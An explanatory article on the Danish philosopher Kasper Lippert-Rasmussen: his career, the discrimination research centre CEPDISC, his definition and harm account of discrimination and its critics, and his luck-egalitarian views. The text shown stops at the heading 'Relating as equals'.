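# Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen: career and work on discrimination, equality and algorithmic fairness

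## Who is Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, and what has his career been?

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (born 1964) is a Danish political philosopher. He is professor of political theory at Aarhus University in Denmark, where he also directs the Centre for the Experimental-Philosophical Study of Discrimination (CEPDISC). He is well known for his work on the ethics of discrimination, which includes *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025) and a large handbook that he edited. Since 2022 he has also published a smaller group of papers on whether algorithms that make predictions about people can be fair to different groups, and readers from computer science or law may come across these first.

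Most of this work concerns what makes discrimination wrong, when it is wrong, and what kind of equality justice requires. Justice might require equal shares of something, such as money or welfare, or relations in which nobody ranks above anybody else. In *Bioethics Research Group and Beyond*, a history of the research group where he started out, Holtug, Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues (2020) explain why an interest in equality would lead someone to study discrimination. Common forms of discrimination leave some people with far less than others, as apartheid in South Africa did on an extreme scale. But many people would object to racial discrimination even if it left nobody worse off, and it is hard to explain why with a theory based only on how much each person has.

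Lawyers and philosophers usually divide discrimination into two kinds. Direct discrimination treats people differently because of their group, as when a landlord rejects every application from someone with an Arabic name. Indirect discrimination applies a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Suppose a warehouse hires only people taller than 180 centimetres, although shorter people could easily reach every shelf. This excludes most women, even though the rule doesn't mention sex and the manager may have no views about women. If the job required that height, the rule might be justified, and it would then not be indirect discrimination.

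### Education and posts

Lippert-Rasmussen studied at Aarhus and then took his doctorate, a D.Phil. in philosophy, at Oxford. His thesis was a critical appraisal of several forms of deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome. (Killing one person to stop two other killings is the stock example.)

In 1994, before finishing his thesis, he joined the Bioethics Research Group at the University of Copenhagen, which Nils Holtug, Klemens Kappel, Jesper Ryberg and Peter Sandøe had founded two years earlier. According to Holtug and colleagues, the group worked in ways that were new to Copenhagen philosophy. Members took turns presenting draft papers for criticism, relied largely on outside grants, and aimed to publish in international journals when most of their Danish colleagues wrote for Danish readers. They were consequentialists,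 who judge acts by their results, and welfarists, who hold that what counts in a result is how well individuals fare. They never agreed on how welfare should be distributed, and Lippert-Rasmussen has mostly worked on the egalitarian side of that argument.

The group dissolved in 1997, when Sandøe left the university. Lippert-Rasmussen stayed in Copenhagen in a series of posts, and his subject gradually shifted. He published on deontological constraints in 1996, equality of opportunity in 1999, luck and responsibility in 2001, and discrimination in 2006, with "The Badness of Discrimination". The University of Copenhagen accepted his 503-page book on the first three topics, *Deontology, Responsibility & Equality* (2005), for public defence as a Dr Phil dissertation, the Danish higher doctorate, according to the bookseller Wordery. In the book he disputes, among other things, that killing is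 morally different from letting die, and he defends the view that natural inequalities, if bad at all, are no less bad than social ones.

A short vita from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen*, describes him as an associate professor at Copenhagen who is writing a book about what discrimination is, why it is wrong and what to do about it. The latest dated papers it lists are from 2006, and the book is presumably the one Oxford University Press published in 2013, so he was still at Copenhagen at some point between those years.

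It is uncertain exactly when he moved to Aarhus, as Holtug and colleagues record the move but give no year. By 2018 he was professor of political theory there, according to the handbook he published that year. A library catalogue entry, IxTheo's *Lippert-Rasmussen, Kasper 1964-*, also lists an associate professorship in philosophy, education and rhetoric at the University of Southern Denmark. The entry is undated and the group's history does not mention the post, so it is unclear when he held it.

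At Aarhus, he works in the Department of Political Science and teaches political theory and the theory of social science. He has also been Professor II in philosophy at the University of Tromsø in Norway, a Norwegian title for a part-time chair held alongside a main post elsewhere. His Tromsø staff page, *Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen*, lists several joint publications with Annamari Vitikainen on refugees, many of them about which refugees a state should prioritize when it will not admit them all. He is also affiliated with the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, one of CEPDISC's partners.

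### Editorial work

Lippert-Rasmussen was associate editor of *Ethics*, one of the main journals in moral and political philosophy, from 2008 to 2020. He gives these dates in *Guest researcher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen will explore the ethics of post hoc interventions*, an interview from his month as a guest at Lund University in Sweden. He has since become associate editor of *Free & Equal*, an open-access journal of ethics and public affairs that dates from 2024, as Aarhus University announced in *Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is new Associate Editor at Free and Equal*. He also chaired the Society for Applied Philosophy, according to a biographical note to his *Deontology, Responsibility, and Equality*.

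His edited books follow the topics of his papers. He and Holtug edited *Egalitarianism* (2006), a collection of new essays on the nature and value of equality. A year later he and Ryberg published a Danish volume on discrimination and ethics, *Født og forbliver lige og frie?* (roughly, "Born and remaining equal and free?"). He wrote its opening chapters, which propose a definition of discrimination and an account of why it is morally problematic. His English book on the same questions came six years later. He also co-edited *A Companion to Applied Philosophy* (2016).

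*The Routledge Handbook of the Ethics of Discrimination* (2018) is the largest of these projects, and Routledge describes it as the first collection of its kind. Its 36 chapters start with concepts, including one each on direct, indirect and statistical discrimination, and then turn to rival explanations of why discrimination is wrong. Richard Arneson writes on harm, Deborah Hellman on social meaning and Sophia Moreau on freedom, and all three philosophers have their own positions in that debate. Later chapters cover particular groups and settings, including race, gender, religion, obesity, physical attractiveness, insurance and personal relationships.

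### Blame and poverty

*The Beam and the Mote* (2023) is about who has the standing to blame others, and in particular why people dismiss blame from a hypocrite whose own faults are worse. Its title comes from the Gospel saying about the person who sees the speck in another's eye and misses the plank in their own. Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that hypocritical blame is wrong partly because the hypocrite claims superiority by holding others to account while accepting no duty to answer for anything.

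He is returning to discrimination in his next book. According to his profile at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, *Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen* (2025), he is writing about poverty discrimination with Bastian Steuwer of Ashoka University in India.

### The centre for the study of discrimination

CEPDISC is the biggest undertaking of his career, at least in money and staff. The Danish National Research Foundation, which finances long-term centres of excellence at Danish universities, chose it as one of ten new centres in 2020. Danish National Research Foundation's *Centre for the Experimental-Philosophical Study of Discrimination (CEPDISC)* lists a grant of 63 million kroner for 1 August 2020 to 31 January 2027, half a year longer than the foundation first announced. Covid-19 delayed the official opening until December 2020. In his speech that day, Lippert-Rasmussen called it the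 only centre in the world dedicated to an experimental-philosophical approach, according to Danish National Research Foundation's *Inauguration of Centre for the Experimental-Philosophical Study of Discrimination (CEPDISC)* (2020). Experimental philosophy uses the surveys and experiments of social science to study questions that philosophers otherwise try to answer by thinking through cases.

The foundation illustrates the need for such a centre with a dispute over theatre tickets. In 2005–6 the Royal Danish Theatre considered a discount for ethnically non-Danish theatregoers, who had made up only 0.1 per cent of its audience in the previous season. A Danish centre that documents and advises on racial discrimination objected that the discount would break the law on race discrimination and ethnic equality. The theatre replied that young people got a discount too. After some public controversy,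 it dropped the plan before introducing it.

The theatre had a point. According to Aarhus University's *Centre of excellence for the study of discrimination to open*, it also offered cheaper tickets to pensioners and disabled people. People do not normally call such discounts discrimination against everyone else. So either the ethnic discount was not discrimination, or the familiar discounts are discrimination too, or there is a difference between them that needs to be explained. CEPDISC's first aim is to explain it by producing a clear definition of discrimination and a classification of its types. Its second aim is to map why people object to some kinds of discrimination and tolerate others, including whether those who disliked the ticket scheme did so for the reasons they would give against apartheid laws. Its third aim is to find out which measures against discrimination work and which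 are acceptable. The theatre is a hard case here too, because the discount might count as affirmative action, as discrimination, or as both.

Aarhus University's *Om CEPDISC* ("About CEPDISC") sets out the working definition the centre uses in its research, which is that discrimination is differential treatment based on membership of socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if perceived membership of it shapes social interaction across many settings, as with groups defined by race or sex. The definition covers the ethnic discount. It arguably also covers the youth discount, since age shapes how people deal with each other nearly everywhere. If it does, any moral difference between the two discounts must come from something other than the fact that they are discriminatory. Researchers also need a definition to know what to count when they measure whether discrimination is rising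 or falling.

The centre plans to use experiments partly because a philosopher's verdict on unclear cases of discrimination may differ from other people's. Clear cases don't need experiments. Apartheid was discriminatory, while nobody would call it discrimination when a court acquits the innocent and sentences the guilty, even though it treats them unequally. For the unclear cases, the centre relies on conjoint experiments, in which respondents judge cases whose features vary independently, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects their judgement. The theatre case could be tested this way by changing the favoured group, the size of the discount and the stated motive to see which change leads people to call it discrimination. In other surveys, representative samples of citizens read short cases together with condensed versions of philosophers' arguments and say whether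 they agree. Some of them then take part in longer interviews.

Experiments also reveal discrimination that people do not report, since people often say they do not discriminate but treat others unequally by race or sex when researchers test them. CEPDISC planned to combine such tests with Denmark's population registers, which record where people went to school, where they work and where they live. Researchers could then test, for instance, whether adults who had poor classmates as children are more or less likely to discriminate against marginalised groups today. Contact theory predicts that mixing with another group reduces hostility towards it, while conflict theory predicts that mixing increases it.

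Lippert-Rasmussen has his own interest in the third aim. Most measures try to reduce discrimination itself, but he told Lund University that philosophers have given too little thought to leaving discrimination alone, at least in some contexts, and preventing its harmful effects instead. He wanted to know whether people's judgement of such measures depends on whether they think discrimination is wrong because it harms people or because it is disrespectful. It probably does. Someone who objects only to the harm would have no complaint left if a measure prevented all of it, but someone who objects to the disrespect still would.

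The word "experimental" in the centre's name describes his colleagues' work better than his own. The political scientists Lasse Laustsen and Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and the psychologist Lotte Thomsen lead much of the empirical research, while he leads the parts on definition and classification. Holtug and colleagues, including Lippert-Rasmussen, wrote in 2020 that his research had so far drawn on empirical studies only "to a very limited degree". Surveys can also prove only so much in ethics, since most people might be wrong about what makes discrimination objectionable. The research programme examines this problem too. Many philosophers see themselves as spelling out what ordinary people already think. If the surveys show that ordinary people think something else, those philosophers must either change their theories or claim an expertise they usually deny having.

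## What does he say discrimination is, and what makes it wrong?

Lippert-Rasmussen treats what discrimination is and what makes it wrong as separate questions. In *The badness of discrimination* (2006), he grants that the most blatant forms of discrimination are outrageous, but thinks it is unclear whether all forms are bad and why the bad ones are. To investigate this, he needs a definition that doesn't assume discrimination is bad. He sketched one in the article and developed it at length in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013).

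### The definition

The core of the definition covers direct discrimination and has three clauses. An employer, say, discriminates against an applicant if:

1. she treats him differently from how she treats other applicants, or would treat them;
2. the difference is to his disadvantage; and
3. the explanation is that she takes him to belong to a different socially salient group from theirs.

The first clause isn't enough on its own. An interpreter who speaks Italian to Italians and German to Germans treats people differently, but nobody is worse off for it. Lippert-Rasmussen gives this example in his Danish article *Er indirekte diskrimination uretfærdig?* ("Is indirect discrimination unjust?", 2023).

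He explains the second clause with a harder case. In Germany in 1938, an employer rejects an applicant because he is Jewish. The applicant emigrates to the United States later that year, and so ends up far better off than if he had got the job and stayed. The employer still discriminated against him, because the disadvantage that counts is being denied the job, however his life went as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* calls this a local rather than a global disadvantage, and traces the distinction to the 2013 book.

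The third clause doesn't require hatred, or even a true belief. An employer who rejects a man because she wrongly thinks he is Muslim has discriminated against him. A restaurant owner with no prejudice also discriminates if he hires ethnically Danish waiters because he knows his guests prefer them. So does an assessor who unknowingly rates publications lower when the author is a woman.

Social salience, which CEPDISC's working definition also uses, depends on how widely membership of a group matters to "the structure of social interactions", in the 2006 wording quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Race, sex and religion clearly qualify. Eye colour and star sign don't, and neither does his own example, former school sports stars from Omaha whose home county has an "s" in its name. An employer who hires only relatives may be acting unfairly but isn't discriminating in this sense.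 Advantaged groups can be as salient as disadvantaged ones, so employers can discriminate against men or white people.

None of the three clauses includes the word "wrong" or an equivalent, so the definition is what philosophers call non-moralised. Someone can call an act discrimination and still ask, without contradicting herself, whether it was justified. For example, a refuge for women who have suffered violence may want a female social worker because its residents will respond to her better. The refuge treats male applicants worse because they are men, but it may be justified in doing so.

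His texts differ slightly on this point. The Danish article adds the condition that the person's group must be irrelevant to how the employer ought to treat him, so the definition might not cover the refuge at all. He calls that condition problematic and does not rely on it. The 2013 book also has a narrower definition, which requires that an act belong to a widespread pattern of such acts that makes it harmful or disrespectful. Meeting this definition does not make an act wrong by definition, but it is "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this version quasi-moralised.

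The Jewish applicant is a clear case on any of these versions. A hospital that hires only non-smokers is a less clear one. It treats smokers differently, to their disadvantage, and because they smoke, so whether it discriminates depends on whether smokers are a socially salient group. Smoking affects where people stand at parties, what they pay for life insurance and perhaps whom they date, but it has much less effect on how police officers, teachers or voters treat them. The answer may well differ between countries and decades. The fact that smokers could quit doesn't rule out discrimination, because people can change their religion too, and employers can certainly discriminate on that basis. Even if smokers do count as a salient group, the hospital can still defend the policy on its merits.

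The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson thinks cases like this show what is wrong with the salience condition. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) he argues for keeping the definition of discrimination strictly separate from the question of what makes it wrong. Someone who narrows the list of traits until only troubling cases remain has probably let unexamined moral judgements into the definition. An employer who turns away everyone with green eyes holds an irrelevant trait against them. If that seems less serious than turning away black applicants, a theory of what makes discrimination wrong should explain why.

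Lippert-Rasmussen has a partial answer. He says that his narrower definition leans towards the objectionable cases, so he isn't hiding the moral judgement. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) also separates generic discrimination, which is just differentiating between people, from group discrimination, which is differentiating between them because they belong to different socially salient groups. He can then say that the green-eyed applicant has suffered only generic discrimination, and may have a complaint of some other kind. On this reading, salience marks out a subject to study. That seems a fair reply, but it concedes something to Eidelson, because it no longer implies that the green-eyed applicant is wrong to use the word "discrimination".

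### What ordinary people count as discrimination

Philosophers who disagree about how to define discrimination often claim that ordinary usage supports their view. Lippert-Rasmussen and four colleagues, most of them at CEPDISC, tested two of these claims in *What is the folk concept of discrimination?* (2024). One is that discrimination requires a comparator, someone the discriminator treats better than the victim. The other is that the discriminator and the victim must belong to different groups, so a woman could not discriminate against women.

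Degn, one of the co-authors, describes the design in her doctoral thesis, *Discrimination of the People, by the People, against the People* (2023). The polling firm YouGov recruited 2,024 Danes, representative of the population by sex, age, education and region. Each read two short stories online, one about ethnicity and hiring at a school, the other about gender and promotion in an organisation. The researchers randomly varied whether somebody else got the job, which group that person belonged to, and which group the decision-maker belonged to. Respondents then rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the decision was discriminatory.

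In both experiments, people saw less discrimination when there was a comparator, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When there was a comparator, respondents were more likely to call the decision discriminatory if the successful candidate came from a different group than the rejected one. Mentioning someone from the majority had a similar effect, even if that person hadn't applied for the job. In the ethnicity story, respondents were also more likely to call the decision discriminatory if the decision-maker belonged to a different group from the victim. This made no difference in the gender story, so ordinary people do seem to think that a woman can discriminate against a woman.

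If discrimination needs no comparator, as the finding suggests, then treating people as unequals can't be what makes it wrong, since there might be only one person involved. But the evidence that it needs none is weak, because respondents may have imagined a comparator from what they know about how employers treat minorities. His own definition allows for an imagined comparator, since it includes how the employer would have treated others.

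Degn also points out that philosophers say an act is discrimination only if there is a comparator, but the survey could show only that people are more likely to call one story discriminatory than another. They might not call either of them that, and in the gender experiment they mostly didn't. Even when a man chose another man over a woman, the average rating was 2.73, below the midpoint of 3. In Degn's own study of 1,487 Americans, a comparable story about hiring averaged 6.52 out of 7. Much of the difference may be because the American story mentioned the employer's dislike of hiring people of that sex, while the Danish one gave only the outcome. Danes may also regard "discrimination" as a more serious accusation.

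Her American results do support one feature of Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. In every story, including those in which a member of a minority treated a member of the majority badly, more than half the respondents saw discrimination.

Philosophers who give up the ordinary concept of "discrimination" risk answering a question that nobody asked, although biologists' work improved when they gave up the word "fish" as too imprecise for classifying animals. Degn thinks the definition closest to ordinary usage should stand until someone shows that it is defective. Lippert-Rasmussen takes a similar view in *Moreau on Discrimination* (2020), where he says that folk concepts are relevant to public debate but that moral argument has to settle what is wrong. He notes that a moral philosopher in the 1950s would have been foolish to build a theory that fitted the discrimination law of the time. CEPDISC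 is now planning further tests. Aarhus University's *WP1*, which describes them, warns that people's answers about hypothetical cases may not match their reactions to real ones.

### The harm account

In *Born Free and Equal?* Lippert-Rasmussen argued that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in a suitable alternative situation where that act of discrimination had not taken place. Whether they have less than their neighbours doesn't matter for this comparison. He thinks this fits what victims say. He later said that when people complain of discrimination, they almost always complain at least partly about being worse off than they would have been without it.

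Whether discrimination harms someone depends on which alternative is suitable for comparison. Suppose a manager fires a woman because of her sex, but his superior would have fired her the same day for selling trade secrets. If we compare what happened with a case where the manager doesn't fire her but his superior still does, the manager did her no harm.

The account is prioritarian, so a loss matters more the worse off the person who suffers it is. It also takes into account whether she deserved the loss. This explains why discrimination against people at the bottom of society usually seems worse than discrimination against people at the top. The account also implies, as Lippert-Rasmussen (2006) argues in *Private Discrimination*, that there is no intrinsic moral difference between private and other discrimination. Whether parents bar a gay son from a family party or an employer refuses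 to hire him, the wrongness depends on how badly he and others fare as a result.

Much of the harm builds up over many acts, such as thousands of rejected applications that together do a great deal to an ethnic minority's position, though each may do little. Lippert-Rasmussen himself raised the difficulty this creates in an objection to Moreau. Global warming is bad, he wrote, but it doesn't obviously follow that his flight to Toronto for a workshop was wrong, since staying at home would have made virtually no difference to the climate. In the same way, an employer could admit that discrimination keeps a minority poor but deny that his own contribution changes anything. The harm account still gives grounds for condemning what he did to the applicant, but it is hard to hold him responsible for the pattern on that account.

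### Disrespect and inequality

The main alternative is that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. In an early version from 1992, the legal scholar Larry Alexander held that it is wrong to treat someone badly out of a false belief that she has lower moral worth. Lippert-Rasmussen replied in 2006 with a thought experiment in which animals and humans have equal moral status. One scientist performs painful experiments on animals because he wrongly believes that they matter less. Another knows that they are our equals and does the same experiments anyway. The first scientist doesn't seem any more disrespectful than the second, so the false belief can't be what makes the treatment disrespectful.

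Eidelson's version avoids this by treating disrespect as a failure of deliberation, in which the discriminator doesn't give the other person's interests the weight they deserve. Both scientists fail in this way, and the second may be worse, because he acts in contempt of something he knows. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that if respecting people means acting on the reasons their moral status provides, we have to know what those reasons are before we can tell who is being disrespectful. Respect is then "parasitic" on some other account of what we owe people, as he puts it in a passage that Thomsen quotes with approval in *No Disrespect*.

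He also worries about any view on which discrimination is wrong because it treats moral equals as unequal. Peter Singer and others have given strong reasons to doubt that all people are moral equals. In *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status*, Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't claim that these doubts are correct, but he wants an explanation of why discrimination is wrong that would still hold if they were.

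Hellman thinks the disrespect lies in what an act expresses, not in anybody's mind. An act demeans someone if, given the history and conventions around it, it marks her as inferior and the person doing it has power over her. Dismissing women for being women has that meaning, while dismissing people whose surnames have three syllables doesn't. The objection is that meaning may not matter on its own. A tourist who innocently repeats a slur and hurts nobody has broken a convention but hardly wronged anyone. If he does hurt someone, or ought to have known better, the harm or the carelessness seems to explain what he did wrong.

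Moreau's theory is the most developed of those that appeal to social inequality. In *Faces of Inequality* (2020) she argues that discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, and that it can do so in three ways:

- It can subordinate them, by keeping their group below others in power and in the consideration it receives.
- It can take away their deliberative freedom, so that they have to plan their lives around other people's assumptions about their sex or race.
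- It can deny them basic goods, meaning those they need in order to be, and be seen as, full members of society.

Lippert-Rasmussen admires Moreau's book but doubts that what is true of a practice is also true of each act within it. Some acts of racial discrimination in the last days of apartheid were so absurd that they may have weakened it, and he asks whether that made them less wrong. He also asks why Moreau objects only when someone is treated as an inferior. If some people validly consented to a lower position, nobody would wrong them, but he suspects that we would still dislike the resulting hierarchy for some of the same reasons we dislike ordinary discrimination.

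### Harmless discrimination

The best-known attack on the harm account came two years after the book, when Adam Slavny and Tom Parr published "Harmless Discrimination" (2015). They argued that discrimination can be wrong even if it harms nobody, and that when it does cause harm, the harm isn't all that makes it wrong.

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first objection. A manager fires a woman because he dislikes women. He convinces her that her work was poor, nobody discovers the real reason, and his act doesn't affect the position of women in general. She soon finds a better-paid job. Most people think he wronged her, but it's hard to see how harm could explain why. The case of the Jewish applicant of 1938 raises the same problem, since his rejection left him better off overall.

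A disadvantage like the woman's loss of that particular job is part of the definition of discrimination. If a defender said that this harm was enough to make the act wrong, then all discrimination would be wrong to some degree by definition, which is the result Lippert-Rasmussen set out to avoid.

Another possible reply, which draws on work by Richard Arneson, is that a society does better if everyone follows a rule against discrimination without calculating the harm each time, and that the manager broke this rule. This explains why we should condemn him in practice, but it doesn't really explain what the woman herself has to complain about.

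In his own reply in 2013, Lippert-Rasmussen accepted that a truly harmless act of this kind may not be wrong, but said that the manager shows a reprehensible character. Thomsen takes a similar view. People often do permissible things for bad reasons, as when someone saves a drowning child only for the reward, and we think less of them without wishing they had done otherwise. Lippert-Rasmussen could answer Slavny and Parr's second objection the same way, since a nasty motive can make a harmful act more blameworthy without making it more wrong. The reply is consistent, but if the woman ever found out, she would probably feel that the manager had done something to *her*, and not just that he was a bad man.

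### Can any single account work?

By 2025 Lippert-Rasmussen was less confident that one explanation was enough. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, he compares accounts based on harm, disrespect and social inequality, and finds that each can explain some standard cases of direct discrimination. They are less able to explain indirect discrimination, implicit bias and discrimination by algorithms. He concludes that the prospects of a monistic account, which traces all wrongful discrimination to a single feature, are "bleak".

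Disrespect does not seem to explain what is wrong with indirect discrimination, because the people who write a neutral rule may think of women as equals and give proper weight to their interests. Harm seems a more promising explanation, but it is hard to say when a rule harms a group. In the Danish article, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a department with equal numbers of men and women, where 60 men receive a pay rise of 10,000 each and 40 women receive 100,000 each. More men than women benefit, but the women get 4 million of the 4.6 million paid out. A prioritarian would also want to know how badly paid the men and women were to begin with. If the men who benefited were the lowest-paid people in the department, she might not object to the rules even if men gained more on average. But this concern for the worst off is very different from what people usually mean by indirect discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen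 concludes that indirect discrimination, as we normally understand it, is not unjust in itself, though there may be good reasons to reduce or ban it.

Social inequality fits better here, and he had praised Moreau for showing how indirect discrimination can subordinate people. But one firm's rule on leave for parents with sick children may barely affect women's standing in society.

Implicit bias raises a different problem. A manager who sincerely believes that women are equal to men, but rates them lower without noticing, doesn't hold the kind of false belief Alexander described. Eidelson can say that the manager fails to give women's interests their due, but he then has to explain why most people blame the manager less than an open sexist.

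This view is closer to his 2013 account than it looks, if we accept Lippert-Rasmussen's later description of that account. In his comments on Moreau, he suggested that it had arguably never been monistic, since it rested on welfare, priority for the worse off, and desert, none of which reduces to the others. He also wondered what difference the dispute between monists and pluralists makes. He has since become warier of desert, at least in its simplest form. According to Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Is discrimination wrong because it is undeserved?*, wrongful discrimination sometimes brings what people get closer to what they deserve. His view has still changed since 2013, when he thought that these three factors, which all concern how well people fare and whether they deserve it, were enough to explain why discrimination is wrong. In 2025 harm is one of three partial explanations.

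Munch and Steglich-Petersen (2025), two colleagues at Aarhus, accept in *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination* that no ordinary moral wrong, such as harming or disrespecting someone, occurs in every case of wrongful discrimination. They propose that the cases share a more general kind of mistake, bias. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they understand bias as roughly a systematic departure from some standard that ought to apply. Different cases can involve different standards, so harm, disrespect and inequality can all matter.

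Indirect discrimination is again the hard case, because Lippert-Rasmussen defines it as something that can happen when nobody is biased, consciously or not. Munch and Steglich-Petersen could reply that a rule can be biased even if the people who apply it are not, much as a coin can be. But then we need to know what standard a fair rule would meet, and whether that standard concerns harm, standing in society or something else. If the standard explains most of what makes indirect discrimination wrong, the moral importance of bias may depend on other moral considerations, as Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the importance of respect does.

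## What does he think equality requires, and can it justify affirmative action?

Under apartheid, black South Africans were worse off than white South Africans because the state discriminated against them. Someone born with a disabling genetic condition may also be worse off than others, although nobody has discriminated against her. In *Luck Egalitarianism* (2016), Lippert-Rasmussen treats both as clear cases of the same injustice, being worse off than others through bad luck. He writes that being born black was bad luck under apartheid, though it isn't bad luck in itself.

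As Lever (2016) explains in her review, also titled *Luck Egalitarianism*, his version of luck egalitarianism offers one sufficient condition for an unjust distribution, not a complete theory of justice. A distribution might be unjust for other reasons, for instance because someone freely agreed to be exploited. Racism can also be troubling even when it doesn't affect anyone's share of anything.

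### Luck and choice

Suppose three farmers start the year with equal farms. A soil disease that nobody could have foreseen or insured against ruins Ida. Jens stakes his farm on a horse race and loses. Karen farms as usual. By December, Ida and Jens have 10 each and Karen has 100. Most luck egalitarians would say that only Ida's shortfall is unjust, because Jens chose to take the risk. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, on whose work Lippert-Rasmussen builds, would add that it is unfair for Ida to end up no better off than Jens, because he thinks equality can be as unfair as inequality if it fails to reflect people's choices.

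In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Justice and Bad Luck*, Lippert-Rasmussen explains why choice matters. The philosopher Susan Hurley showed that equality doesn't remove the influence of luck, so that can't be what makes equality good. Suppose one castaway lands on a fertile island and another on a barren one, and a stranger then dumps a shipload of fertiliser on the barren island. The castaways become equal, but neither had any control over that, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as their inequality was. The luck egalitarian's best reply is that equality is the starting point and needs no support from luck, which only explains which departures from equality are acceptable. Jens's is acceptable because it is fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable results of their voluntary choices.

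Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, luck egalitarians call Jens's misfortune bad *option luck*, the result of a gamble he could have declined, and Ida's bad *brute luck*. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that the distinction needs several repairs:

- A farmer must choose between a field with a 75 per cent risk of frost and one with a 70 per cent risk of flooding. If she picks the first and loses her crop, she did take an avoidable risk, but the alternative was hardly any safer. Most of her loss is brute bad luck.
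- Someone runs into a burning house to save a person who is better off than she is, as morality requires, and needs expensive treatment for her burns. She chose the risk, but it seems unjust that she should be even worse off because of it.
- Someone cooperates with a stranger because he doesn't want to exploit her, knowing that she may exploit him, and she does. He gambled and lost, but the resulting inequality still seems unjust.

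Some luck egalitarians would drop the distinction. They point out that Jens chose to bet but not to lose. Carl Knight defends this "all-luck" view in a 2025 book that Duff reviews in *Leaving Nothing to Chance by Carl Knight*. Lippert-Rasmussen has pointed out that the view is less drastic than it looks, because someone can think that gambling makes a distribution less just and still think it better, all things considered, to let the results stand.

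It is also hard to separate luck from effort. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines four people who share a fixed total of 80. Suppose that talent is pure luck and effort is not, so that rewards should depend on effort alone:

| | Effort | Talent | Actual reward | Reward with luck neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | Low | 20 | 22.5 |
| Beatrice | High | High | 30 | 22.5 |
| Dorothy | Low | High | 20 | 17.5 |
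| Adam | Low | Low | 10 | 17.5 |

Now suppose that Adam would have worked hard if he had been talented, and that Beatrice would have been lazy if she had been untalented. Adam can say that he differs from Beatrice only because of bad luck. But if rewards also depend on what people would have done with other talents, Claude, who would have worked hard with or without talent, should get more than Beatrice, although they work equally hard now. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think this refutes luck egalitarianism, but he admits that each solution creates new problems.

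A luck egalitarian also has to say what people should have equal amounts of, which is usually taken to be either resources, such as money, or welfare. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks people should be equally well off in terms of what they care about for its own sake, provided they do not care about it unreasonably. This includes their own welfare but also their ideals and the welfare of others, so a parent might be badly off because her child is suffering. Lever objects that people care about some trivial things for their own sake, such as ice cream, while shelter and medical care are very important even if people want them only as means. But someone without shelter will soon do badly in most of the things she cares about for their own sake, which seems to weaken the objection. Still, Lever is right that a government can measure income much more easily than it can find out what its citizens ultimately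 value.

She also doubts that luck explains what was wrong with apartheid. If people could have chosen their race, it would still have been unjust to deny basic rights to those who chose to be black. This seems correct, and Lippert-Rasmussen can accept it because his condition is only a sufficient one. He can say that apartheid was unjust for more than one reason, but then luck is only part of the explanation, even in one of his own leading examples.

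### The dispute with Anderson

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson coined the term "luck egalitarianism" in a 1999 article, "What Is the Point of Equality?", but she meant it only as "a name for the obituary", according to the introduction to an interview with Anderson (2014). She complained that the view is too harsh on people who make bad choices. If an uninsured driver carelessly causes an accident, luck egalitarians seem to have no objection to leaving him at the roadside. She also complained that the view insults the people it is meant to help. She imagined a state agency sending out cheques with letters telling the recipients that the money is compensation for being untalented or ugly.

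Anderson concluded that the point of equality is to end oppression and create a community in which people stand as equals. In her view, everyone needs enough to take part in civil society and politics as an equal, which may require a great deal of redistribution, but beyond that the state doesn't need to correct for luck. In Oxford Political Review's *On the Democracy of Equals* (2019), she asks why someone else's greater talent should count as an injury, and says she is glad there are brilliant scientists because everyone benefits from their discoveries.

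Luck egalitarians have several answers to the charge of harshness. Lippert-Rasmussen's core claim is that inequalities resulting from bad luck are objectionable, which doesn't require anyone to abandon people who chose badly. Charity may require the state to treat a motorcyclist who crashed without a helmet, and some luck egalitarians think justice requires it too when someone would otherwise be very badly off. He also thinks Anderson's view has trouble with responsibility. If society guarantees everyone a high standard of living however recklessly they behave, careful people will have to pay for the same person's mistakes again and again. If it guarantees only a low standard, her view gives no reason to help the worse off rather than the best off once everyone has reached that standard.

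He answers the charge of insult by arguing that a true principle "neither stigmatizes anyone" nor gives anyone an incentive to do anything. People who apply the principle can stigmatize others or create incentives, but they can also decide not to send the letters. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff had raised a similar worry about claimants who must prove to officials that they have no talent. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that if this humiliates people who are already worse off through bad luck, luck egalitarians themselves have a strong reason not to ask for the proof.

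This deals with the letters, but Axelsen and Bidadanure (2018) argue in *Unequally egalitarian* that it misses the political point. Politicians already justify cutting benefits by claiming that the unemployed chose not to work, and a theory centred on individual responsibility makes this easier. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think that philosophers should choose principles for their political effects. Axelsen and Bidadanure don't want philosophers to become activists, but they think it matters how others are likely to use a theory.

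He also tried to absorb Anderson's concern into his own theory by treating social standing as a good. If Mary relates to John as a superior to an inferior, she has more of this good than he does, and luck egalitarians can object to that as they would to any other inequality that John isn't responsible for. Axelsen and Bidadanure reply that standing exists only in the way Mary and John treat and regard each other, so they don't each have an amount of it, as they do of money. Contempt can be objectionable even if it leaves nobody with less. This resembles Slavny and Parr's case against the harm account of discrimination, and Axelsen and Bidadanure cite their article.

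### Relating as equals

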